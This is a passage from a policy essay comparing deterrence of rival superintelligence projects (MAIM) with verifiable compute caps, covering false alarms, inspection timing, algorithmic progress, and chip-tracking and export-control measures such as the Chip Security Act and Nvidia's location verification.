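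But advocates of deterrence believe that a rival with superintelligence could dominate everyone else, which makes *L* enormous. A government that thought missing a real project was twenty times worse than a wrongful attack would need to be only about 5% sure that the project was real before attacking. By this arithmetic, the 9% alarm is enough to justify an attack for anyone who puts the ratio above about ten and a half. The government should gather more evidence first, and usually it could, but it would be tempted not to if it believed that time was running out.

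### Misjudged threats

Jason Ross Arnold's critique of MAIM, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), gives a hypothetical example of a false positive. The United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington activates its sabotage plans, and China may retaliate.

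In this example, the American analysts may have counted every chip correctly and known where each one was, but they misread what the chips were for. Under a cap on the stock of chips, that error wouldn't affect the finding, because compliance would depend on the size of the stockpile and not the reason for it. Intent would matter later, when the parties have to decide whether a violation was deliberate or a bookkeeping mistake.

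For Arnold, a false negative would mean that American spies miss a powerful new model architecture and China reaches superintelligence first. He thinks states risk paying too much attention to compute, chips and data centers and too little to algorithms, architectures and ways of learning from less data. His evidence is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 whose developers spent much less and needed much less infrastructure than American developers did for their leading models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, and they could not have predicted the model from a complete list of Chinese data centers.

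A compute cap has the same weakness. If a rival trained a dangerous model with fewer operations than the cap allows, the verifier would correctly report that the rival had complied. Better inspections wouldn't help, because the error would be in the limit the states chose. A deterring state has no agreed limit to check against, so the same surprise would count as a failure of its own intelligence gathering.

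AI Frontiers also describes how fear can escalate. Each side may decide to attack first because it expects its rival to attack if the rival thinks it is close to superintelligence. Both sides also have reason to spread false information that makes their projects look less advanced, since that lowers the risk of sabotage. A rival that discovered the deception would presumably trust later reassurances even less, including true ones.

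In their 2025 critique of MAIM, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller similarly doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack. They warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and misperceptions would become much more likely. Mazarr restates the argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

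Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race, not MAIM, for these dangers, and expect states to escalate early or by mistake if they do nothing to cooperate. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. They think MAIM makes mistakes less likely because states would discuss their red lines, agree on an escalation ladder and open their projects to some verification.

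Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that the danger doesn't come from the doctrine, since a state can fear a rival's data center without one. Their reply is less convincing about what happens after a mistake. A state that has prepared its attacks and announced that it will use them can act on a false alarm faster than one that hasn't, and it may feel that it has to act to keep its threats credible. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that cyber commands prepare such attacks anyway.

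The escalation ladder does make some errors less harmful. If a state secretly disrupts a training run that turns out to be harmless, the developer loses some time and money, but nobody has to die. *W* in the formula is then smaller, so weaker evidence is enough to justify acting, but states would also act more often. A state that responded to each of the 219 alarms with minor covert sabotage would disrupt about 200 innocent businesses, and some of them would eventually notice.

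Much of the disagreement is about *L*. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with the practical benefits often taking years to arrive. If so, a state that misses one step can still catch up, so it can wait for better evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that fully automated AI research could produce an overwhelming lead soon after it begins, in which case a state might never recover from missing a single project. Nobody can settle this in advance. Mazarr acknowledges that what governments believe about it matters at least as much as the truth, and adds that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think it is facing such a decisive moment.

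His own proposal could also make errors more likely. He wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI, and to hide, disperse and harden parts of its own AI infrastructure so that nobody can disable it with a first strike. If both countries followed this advice, each would have less to fear from an attack but would know less about what the other was doing. That might still be a good tradeoff, because a state that can survive a surprise attack doesn't have to react to every alarm.

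### Who decides how much uncertainty is acceptable?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about other issues, including how the inspections would work, and they never reached a comprehensive ban.

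The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, but not underground. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* concludes that it "banned only what could be seen". The nearest equivalent for AI would be a cap so high that only very large data centers could break it.

Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that three and seven were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, not numbers that came from a seismologist. Inspections gave reassurance, but they also gave the other side a chance to spy.

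In the invented country with 219 flagged buildings, inspectors who picked three at random each year would have about a 24% chance of finding a hidden cluster. With seven, they would have about a 48% chance. Calculation can't determine whether 24% is enough to deter a cheat, or whether the improvement is worth four more foreign visits. Better technology can make the dispute over the number of visits unnecessary. If a second, independent method had cut the list to 18 hidden sites and 2 innocent buildings, three visits would be certain to reach a hidden site.

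Politicians on both sides of a debate can use technical uncertainty to support their position. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to describe a dispute over whether a country could muffle a nuclear test by detonating it in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but nobody knew how well it would work in practice. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favorable to a cheat and said that any remaining possibility of cheating was enough to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard the trick would be and what would happen to a country caught doing it.

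The power-meter study could easily lead to the same kind of argument. An opponent of a compute cap could cite its finding that a meter leaves room for hidden work equal to 116% of a chip's capacity, without mentioning that this bound may be unreachable. A supporter could cite its finding that verifiers can bring the figure down to 6%, and leave out that one of the necessary checks doesn't exist yet.

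Daley suggests that governments have scientists test verification methods before their positions harden. They would agree beforehand on what kind of cheating to test for, disclose who paid, publish the range of uncertainty and have others repeat the tests. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He admits that there aren't two decades to do this for AI, and that governments can't use such testing to determine how much remaining risk they should accept.

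From the 1970s, when Washington negotiated limits on nuclear missiles with Moscow, American arms controllers used a more practical standard than certainty. They asked whether they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. A few undetected weapons would not matter if they couldn't change the outcome of a war. Daley wants a similar standard for AI, with verifiers able to detect "consequential cheating" early enough to respond.

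Whether a meter is good enough to verify a compute cap depends partly on a political decision about which violations count as "significant". A secret run slightly above the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP would break the rules, but dozens of existing models already exceed that cap, so one more might not threaten anyone. If states instead set a cap of 10^25 and agreed that only a run of 10^26 or more would be militarily significant, a meter with all the added checks and assumptions would be good enough at the example site, because only 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP could stay hidden. A meter with only the clock-speed check and re-running would not be good enough, because 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP could stay hidden.

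A rival that knows the verifier will overlook anything below 10^26 FLOP may treat that as the real cap. The margins also add up across sites. If the rival could combine the work into one run, ten sites that each leave room for 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP could together hide more than four times the amount the parties had called significant.

Both sides of a treaty have to accept the standard of proof before anyone applies it. Under deterrence, the would-be attacker decides alone how sure it needs to be, and its rival may not learn that standard until after the attack.

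## How fresh must the information be?

A state planning sabotage can use a list of sites that is several months old. But to decide whether to attack, it must know how far the rival's project has progressed, and that can change within days. A verifier can check old records at any time, but it may have anywhere from a few hours to most of a year to stop a violation before the rival has a finished model, depending on the compute cap and the number of chips.

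### What changes slowly and what changes fast

The speeds in this table are rough inferences from how companies build and run data centers.

| What the state knows | How soon it can be out of date | What the mistake costs a saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Where the buildings and power lines are | Months or years | It overlooks new sites |
| How well the buildings would withstand an attack | Years for burial, perhaps weeks for air defenses | A missile attack fails |
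| How to get into the operator's network | Any day | A cyberattack fails |
| Which job runs in which building | Hours or days | It attacks the wrong building |
| How far the project has got | Days or weeks | It attacks too early or too late |
| Whether the developer has copied the model elsewhere | Minutes or hours | It destroys the building but not the model |

An old list of sites is wrong mainly because it leaves out new ones. By Epoch AI's estimates, the world's AI compute grew by about a third between November 2025 and the end of March 2026. A list that covered all of it in November would have covered only about three quarters by spring, although the addresses on it would still have been correct. Analysts have plenty of time to notice a big new site before it opens. If it takes 18 months to build, satellite pictures taken every three months give them about six chances.

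A developer can move a model out of a building far faster than anyone can construct a new building. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy a two-terabyte, partly trained model to another site in about 27 minutes. A saboteur who learned yesterday that the only copy was at one site can't be sure that this is still true today.

Some attacks also need fresher information than others. A military can keep a building's address on file for years, but hackers can lose their access whenever the operator changes a password or updates its software. They also risk discovery each time they check that they still have access. A state that follows Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to prefer cyberattacks to missiles therefore has to keep renewing its information.

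### Acting before the run ends

To interrupt a training run, a state has to do four things before the run finishes:

time to notice + time to confirm + time to decide + time to attack < length of the run

Suppose spies report the 100-day run on 10,000 H100-equivalents 30 days after it starts, analysts need another 20 days to confirm which building it uses, and the government takes 14 more to decide and attack. The attack comes on day 64, with 36 days of training left. But a run of 10^27 FLOP on a million H100-equivalents lasts only 29 days, so it would finish before the spies' first report arrived.

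The state could gain time by acting on earlier signs, such as chip deliveries, but it would be more likely to attack something harmless.

### How long would automated research take?

Analysts can estimate how long a training run will last, but it is much harder to estimate how long fully automated AI research would take to give its owner a decisive lead. The case for deterrence depends heavily on that second length of time.

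Hendrycks and Khoja say that rivals would have plenty of time to disrupt such research, because most projections give it months to years to produce superintelligence. They are answering a claim they attribute to David Abecassis of MIRI, that it could take only days to weeks. But the original essay, MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, doesn't contain that figure. It says only that others find it plausible that the process could be too quick for a rival to identify and respond to.

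Jason Ross Arnold mentions even shorter times in his article for AI Frontiers. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described a "fast takeoff" as taking "minutes, hours, or days". Arnold treats this as a possibility that frightened governments would have to consider, not as a forecast.

Earlier in the same essay, Hendrycks and Khoja write that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage "only shortly after" it starts research at machine speed. This is consistent with their reply only if a few months counts as "shortly". Neither their essay nor MIRI's sets out the projections behind its view.

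How far AI has to advance and how much automation speeds up the advance are best considered separately. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides a scale for the distance by combining 1,324 test scores from 179 AI models into a single measure of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a gap of 1.05. The best models have improved by about 0.55 a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), so at that pace a gap of this size takes about 23 months.

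For the speed-up, Hendrycks and Khoja quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who imagined doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". Those would be 10 and 120 times the normal pace, respectively.

| Advance needed for a decisive lead | At the normal pace | 10 times faster | 120 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gap like GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 23 months | 10 weeks | 6 days |
| Five such gaps | 9.5 years | 11 months | 4 weeks |

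The middle column is close to Hendrycks and Khoja's view, and the last to the one they attribute to Abecassis. Much of the dispute may therefore be about the speed-up, although nobody knows how many gaps a decisive lead would require. The scale is also imperfect because, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, a single number can't fully describe what a model can do.

One reason to expect the slower column is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 100,000 H100-equivalents 29 days, however quickly the AI researchers think. If each of five advances needed a new run of that size, the runs alone would take almost five months. But developers can improve a model considerably after its main training, and better algorithms could make the runs shorter. So the dispute depends partly on whether each advance needs a large new run.

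Ho and colleagues' data are more useful for estimating when such research might begin than how fast it would go. They relate their scale to how long people take to do the tasks that AI systems can complete. If the trend continues, systems in October 2028 could complete tasks that take a person about 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call this forecast naive because it extends the trend without accounting for what might slow progress.

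They also find that their method can detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. This would give a deterring state a valuable warning, but the method needs test scores, and they excluded any model with scores on three or fewer tests. A government that automated its research in secret would be very unlikely to publish its results. The deterring state's spies would have to obtain them from inside the project, and soon enough to be useful.

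Arnold describes a government that suspects a rival is close to a breakthrough and must choose between waiting for clearer information and attacking at once. Waiting two weeks for another report would use up a fifth of a ten-week advance, which may be reasonable if it avoids a mistaken attack. The same wait would be far too long if the whole advance took six days.

MIRI proposes drawing the red line earlier, because a state that responds only to automated research is acting "as late in the game as one could possibly react". Hendrycks and Khoja say that if automated research turned out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as the red line, inspections could help states commit to earlier ones with wider safety margins. An earlier line would make the dispute over speed less important.

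The dispute also affects whether states would agree to inspections. Daley, writing in August 2026, doesn't settle whether a temporary lead in AI would last, but he thinks states are most likely to share warnings with each other if neither can be certain that a lead would last. A leader that expected to gain a lasting monopoly within weeks would have little reason to accept monitoring, and its rivals would have to rely on their spies when they had the least time.

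### How soon a cluster could break a cap

A verifier can investigate a suspected breach of a compute cap months later, if the operator has kept honest records. But the rival may have the finished model by then. Daley writes that if verifiers detect a banned run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they have "information, not a warning".

Late information still has some value because other states can respond by imposing penalties or leaving the agreement, and that prospect may deter cheating. But they can't take the model back, because they can't be sure they have found every copy.

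The warning time comes from rearranging the formula for the size of a training run:

time to breach = cap / (chips × peak rate × utilization)

For 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents at 40% utilization and a cap of 10^25 FLOP:

10^25 / (10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days

The table gives the same calculation for other caps and smaller clusters.

| Size of cluster | Cap of 10^24 FLOP | Cap of 10^25 FLOP | Cap of 10^27 FLOP |
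|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* assumes slower violations that take several months. Under the two lower caps, a large cluster could finish an illegal run before inspectors had arranged travel.

Daley therefore wants chips to produce trustworthy records during training. He also wants a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity and a series of penalties, such as extra inspections or trade restrictions. The agreement he considers requires states to declare any training run above a certain size before it begins, so that a rival learns about it at the start. It doesn't limit the size of runs. Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap, but it reduces the risk of a surprise.

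### How often inspectors would have to visit

A rival could secretly use a declared data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents for an illegal run. Even if inspectors would recognize the run if they arrived while it was going on, visiting every 90 days on a fixed schedule would let the rival start the day after they leave. If the cap is 10^25 FLOP, the run would finish 87 days before they return.

Surprise visits are better. If the run lasts *t* days and visits come at random, once every *T* days on average, the chance that inspectors arrive during the run is

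1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

A 90% chance of at least one visit during the run requires an average gap between visits equal to the length of the run divided by 2.3. That gap is 3 hours under a cap of 10^24, 30 hours under a cap of 10^25 and four months under a cap of 10^27. Even then, the first visit might come too late in the run to stop it.

Visits can't realistically enforce the two lower caps at a site this large. Verifiers would need equipment that monitored the chips continuously, or chips that stopped automatically at the limit. Verifiers could also slow the violation down. If slow links kept training within groups of 128 chips, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take more than seven months instead of seven hours.

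If the rival moves chips to a secret site instead, the verifier gains the time it takes to transport and install them. Suppose this takes 30 days. Under a cap of 10^25, the rival finishes its run about 33 days after removing the chips. Inspectors who count the chips every 90 days could easily miss both the move and the run, while inspectors who count monthly would notice the missing chips before the run ended. Under a cap of 10^27, the rival would need 320 days, so 90-day inspections would give inspectors at least three chances to notice.

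Inspection visits, however frequent, don't help with chips that inspectors have never known about. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could, in the 120 days the draft treaty allows for registering clusters, do about 400 training runs in a row that each break the treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP.

### What nuclear inspectors aim for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a similar problem. A state could remove nuclear material from a civilian site and make it into a weapon before inspectors noticed. The agency therefore sets a target for how soon it should detect a removal and uses that target to decide how often to inspect.

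The targets in the table are from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary. The times needed to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon are from the 2022 edition, which gives the same times as the earlier one.

| Material | Time to make weapon parts | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor | 7 to 10 days as metal, 1 to 3 weeks in other forms | 1 month |
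| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium that needs further enrichment, or thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The agency allows more time for material that is further from use in a weapon. A treaty on compute could do the same, with constant monitoring for large clusters and occasional visits to small ones. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could exceed a cap of 10^25 FLOP in three days, while a cluster of 1,000 would take 290 days.

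Even the nuclear targets don't guarantee a warning. A state with plutonium metal could make the parts for a weapon in 7 to 10 days, but the target for detection is a month. The 7 to 10 days leave out transport and assembly, so a finished weapon would take somewhat longer. The 2001 glossary also allows longer targets in countries where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

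A one-month target would work well for a cap of 10^27, because inspectors would visit about nine times during a 290-day run. It would be far too slow for 100,000 H100-equivalents under either of the lower caps. A cheat with nuclear material also has to move and process it, so inspectors can notice that it is missing, whereas a cheat who uses declared chips may only have to run a different program on them.

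### How a cap ages

These calculations treat the cap as fixed, but better algorithms let developers build more capable AI under the same cap every year. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that states would have to keep lowering the cap to cover the same dangerous capabilities.

Estimates of how quickly this happens vary widely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) discusses an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. It finds that the gain depends on the size of the training run. For small runs of 10^16 FLOP, the gain may have been only 20 times over the decade, or about 1.35 times a year. Ho and colleagues report higher estimates than earlier work but describe their results as broadly consistent with it.

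Here is what a cap of 10^25 FLOP would allow after two years, in terms of today's algorithms:

- At 1.35 times a year: 10^25 × 1.35² ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP
- At 2.7 times a year: 10^25 × 2.7² ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

At the faster rate, a developer could obey the cap and still build a model that would need more than seven times the permitted compute today, compared with less than twice at the slower rate. But the slower rate comes from runs 100 million times smaller than even the strictest proposed cap, so states would be unwise to rely on it.

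Progress has also been very uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which modern language models use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If future gains also come in a few big jumps, a treaty that lowered the cap by a fixed percentage each year might be too strict for a long time and then suddenly too loose.

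Lowering the cap gives verifiers less time to detect a breach. To keep a cap of 10^25 equally strict after two years at the faster rate, states would have to reduce it to about 1.4 × 10^24. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach the new limit in less than 10 hours instead of three days. For a cap of 10^27, the time would fall from 290 days to about 40, which is barely longer than the IAEA's one-month target. States must therefore either monitor faster or accept more capable models.

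Better chips add to the problem. If hardware efficiency doubles every two years, a hidden building can do twice as much computation with the same electricity after two years. Today a 10-megawatt site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs 29 days for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. With both improvements, the same site could produce an equally capable model in about two days. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether bans on some kinds of research could slow the decline in the compute that dangerous models need. Such bans would also need to be verified, and a new algorithm is much easier to hide than a data center.

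### Capability without another training run

A developer can also make a finished model more capable by using more compute when it runs. A reasoning model works through a problem in many steps before it answers, and it can often solve harder problems if it can take more steps. Daley points out that this can add capabilities without a new training run, so he doesn't consider training compute a permanent measure of what AI can do.

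A developer that trains a model with just under 10^25 FLOP has obeyed a cap of that size. Over the next 90 days, a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents could use 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP to run the model, about 31 times as much as training took. A cap on training runs doesn't restrict this use. The benefit of running a model with more compute also varies by task, so states can't correct for it by lowering the training cap by a standard amount.

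A cap on the stock of chips would limit the compute available for running models as well as for training them. But it would also become less effective over time, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models on the same chips.

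## Who holds the data?

Chip makers, cloud operators, AI companies and utilities keep records that a state needs to verify a compute cap, and many of these organizations answer to the government under inspection. A state planning sabotage can collect most of the information it needs from outside the rival's territory, without anyone's permission.

In the table, a tenant is a customer who rents the computers, and model identity means which model a job trains or runs. The last two columns are inferences from what an attack and an inspection involve.

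| Data | Who holds it | How another state could get it | For strike-readiness | For a compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site location | Owner, planning office, utility | Satellites, permits, news reports | Essential | Needed, above all for undeclared sites |
| Power capacity | Utility, owner | Images of cooling equipment, permits, spying on the grid | A rough figure is enough | Useful as a check on declared work |
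| Protection | Owner, armed forces | Satellites for burial and air defenses, hackers or insiders for network security | Essential | Not needed |
| Chip sales | Chip makers, distributors, export offices | Reports from its own companies, customs records | Helps to predict how fast the rival would recover | Essential |
| Chip location | Owner, sometimes the chip maker | Inspections, shipping records, chips that report where they are | Needed for the main clusters only | Essential |
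| Tenant | Cloud operator | Insiders, intercepted messages, disclosure rules | Essential if the project rents its computers | Needed to add up one developer's work |
| Workload logs | Cloud operator, AI company | Inspections, theft | Helps with timing | Essential |
| Model identity | AI company | Inspections, spies | Needed to recognize the feared project | Essential |

A data center's location, power and most kinds of protection are physical facts. It draws electricity and gives off heat, and its owner can't stop satellites from passing over it. But the main evidence of what its chips did last month is a log kept by the operator, who can withhold or change it.

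Existing rules on AI depend on what developers choose to report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares the European Union's AI Act, a former American reporting requirement and Britain's voluntary testing, none of which included an independent technical way to check a developer's figure for training compute.

A verifier can make lying harder by asking several data holders about the same activity. An operator that hides a training run needs a false log that still matches the utility's meter readings and the chip maker's invoices. This works best when the companies are independent of each other and of the government.

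### What a state can learn without permission

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten methods by the cooperation they require:

- **No access:** satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, and financial intelligence such as reports of suspicious payments for AI hardware.
- **Access:** inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers.
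- **Special hardware:** chips that report their location, and chips that report forbidden uses.

Strike-readiness relies almost entirely on methods that need no access. Verifiers of a compute cap can use the same methods to look for hidden sites, but they need inspections or special hardware to learn what known chips are doing. Wasil and colleagues think even inspectors could probably detect illegal training only if the chips kept logs of their activity.

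They also describe ways to evade each method. An owner could put a data center inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use, pump the heat into a lake, or buy chips through shell companies. It could deceive inspectors by falsifying its logs or moving the work to an organization that hasn't registered as an AI developer. Changing a log may take an afternoon, far less time than the years of construction needed to hide a building from satellites.

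Wasil and colleagues expected that a good measurement of a data center's energy use would give a reasonable estimate of its FLOP, at least for large violations. Kimpson and colleagues' later measurements suggest that the estimate would be far too imprecise for most of the proposed caps.

Cloud operators hold better data and already collect it for billing. According to Ansari, they record which chips a customer used, for how many hours, how the chips were connected and how much power they drew. Software trained on such data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who were trying to evade detection. Billing records also leave out companies that own their data centers, and an operator can't see what a customer rents elsewhere.

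Ansari rates 20 hardware-related methods by how ready they are and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, for example, but the counters exist for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough.

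### Where the pattern breaks down

A saboteur also needs inside information about what a project is for and how close it is to finishing. Spies, hackers and informants can supply this information without the rival's consent, but they are much less dependable than satellites.

Stolen information is more useful to a saboteur than to a verifier. A saboteur could learn from one stolen log which building the feared project runs in, and may not need to know anything else. A verifier who stole the same log would know about one building for one period, and would still have to account for the rest of the rival's chips. The verifier might also be unable to show the log to other treaty members without exposing its source.

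Chip sales are the exception that helps a verifier, because the seller may be in the verifier's own country. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes American licensing records that a congressional committee chairman released in November. By May 11, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. American officials therefore knew how many chips each company had permission to buy, without sending an inspector to China.

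But none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the H200, the chip at the center of the policy. An analyst who had counted every approved chip as a delivered H100-equivalent would have added 880,000 to a Chinese stock that Koopmanschap and Barten put at 1.12 million, overstating it by almost 80%. To confirm deliveries, a verifier would need the seller's invoices and shipping records as well as the licenses.

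Even invoices identify only the buyer. Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer, has faced allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues summarize New York Times reporting that Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November 2026. Nvidia's invoices could establish what Megaspeed bought, but not who used the chips afterwards.

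### Following chips after the sale

The United States needs to track chips after a sale to enforce its export controls, so it is already trying out some of the checks that a cap on AI compute would require. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers methods that officials or companies could introduce within about a year to check where the chips are, who has them, and what the owner does with them.

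Location is the easiest fact to check. Inspectors can visit, though this takes a lot of staff. A video tour is cheaper, but the owner could stage it or fake it with AI. Chips can also report their own location once they are running, but not while they are in a warehouse.

A seller can check a buyer before a sale with software that searches company filings for hidden owners, but the software can't monitor what happens later. The checks on use are the weakest, since they only compare the buyer's stated purpose with its known line of business. A seller might notice that a furniture company had ordered 10,000 AI chips, but it wouldn't learn whether a genuine cloud company's customer was training a model above the cap.

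The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces these controls for the Commerce Department, has a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar judges that even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would not fully make up the shortfall. He therefore favors checks by exporters and accredited private auditors, although no accreditation system exists yet. He also suggests that export checks could serve as a trial for verifying international agreements. That seems right for counting and locating chips, but the checks would give verifiers very little practice with workload logs.

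Washington has started to demand more information about data centers' customers. Its November rule on overseas data centers requires a license for advanced chips if the data center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects sellers to obtain records of how the data center checks its customers and their owners. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the seller must resolve the problem before going ahead. Because data centers in third countries want American chips, the United States can learn about their Chinese customers without asking China.

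The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% utilization, that many chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in 39 days, or 10^25 in just under 13 months. A developer could rent slightly less than the limit from each of several data centers. The rule adds up the capacity of data centers that share work, but sellers would first have to know that the work was shared.

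Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule has been in force since November 19. Its legal basis is uncertain, however. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its regulations didn't cover the service of providing computing capacity. BIS had also supported a separate bill, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress.

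Other governments can collect such data. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centers there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. If Malaysia shared these disclosures, a verifier could compare them with the sellers' records.

### Chips that report where they are

When a chip reports its location by exchanging signals with a server, the reply time limits how far away it can be, because signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond:

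greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

A reply after one millisecond means the chip is within 100 kilometers. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The owner would need the chip's secret key to fake a nearby location.

The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip sold to Brazil has ended up in China, but not to identify a building, and it may not distinguish Singapore from the neighboring Malaysian city of Johor Bahru. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart consider it an advantage that a chip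 might reveal only its general location.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software runs on the customer's servers and sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia operates. It can also provide cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, but not on the older generation that includes the H100 and H200.

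EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia's software uses communication delays to estimate a GPU's location. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will confirm locations during government audits. It has also given no start date for the tracking requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse. The software covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each did the work of two H100s, 100,000 would be about 1% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in March.

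Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, which had not passed as of early December. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

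The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. It also allowed periodic on-site audits instead of electronic tracking. Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could move smuggled chips before an expected visit. The objection is sound, but surprise visits would largely solve the problem.

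The chip industry has disputed whether tracking works. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review and adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. Nvidia's new requirement suggests that at least basic tracking is practical against ordinary smugglers, but it is much weaker evidence that tracking would work against a government with its own chip engineers.

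A compute cap would need a different system. The American bill covers exported chips, so it wouldn't help China count the chips in American data centers, and it can't cover chips that China makes for itself. Nvidia's readings also go to an American company, which Beijing would have little reason to trust. The two sides would need tracking servers that neither could control alone.

### American records and Chinese records

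A Chinese analyst can learn a lot about American data centers from public documents. To study Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, Epoch AI combined land-use maps and permits for gas turbines with images of the cooling equipment. 404 Media reports that Epoch put the site's power at 691 megawatts. For Colossus 2 in Memphis, Epoch used Elon Musk's social media posts to help estimate that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running. Disclosure rules vary between states and towns, so the public record has gaps even in the United States.

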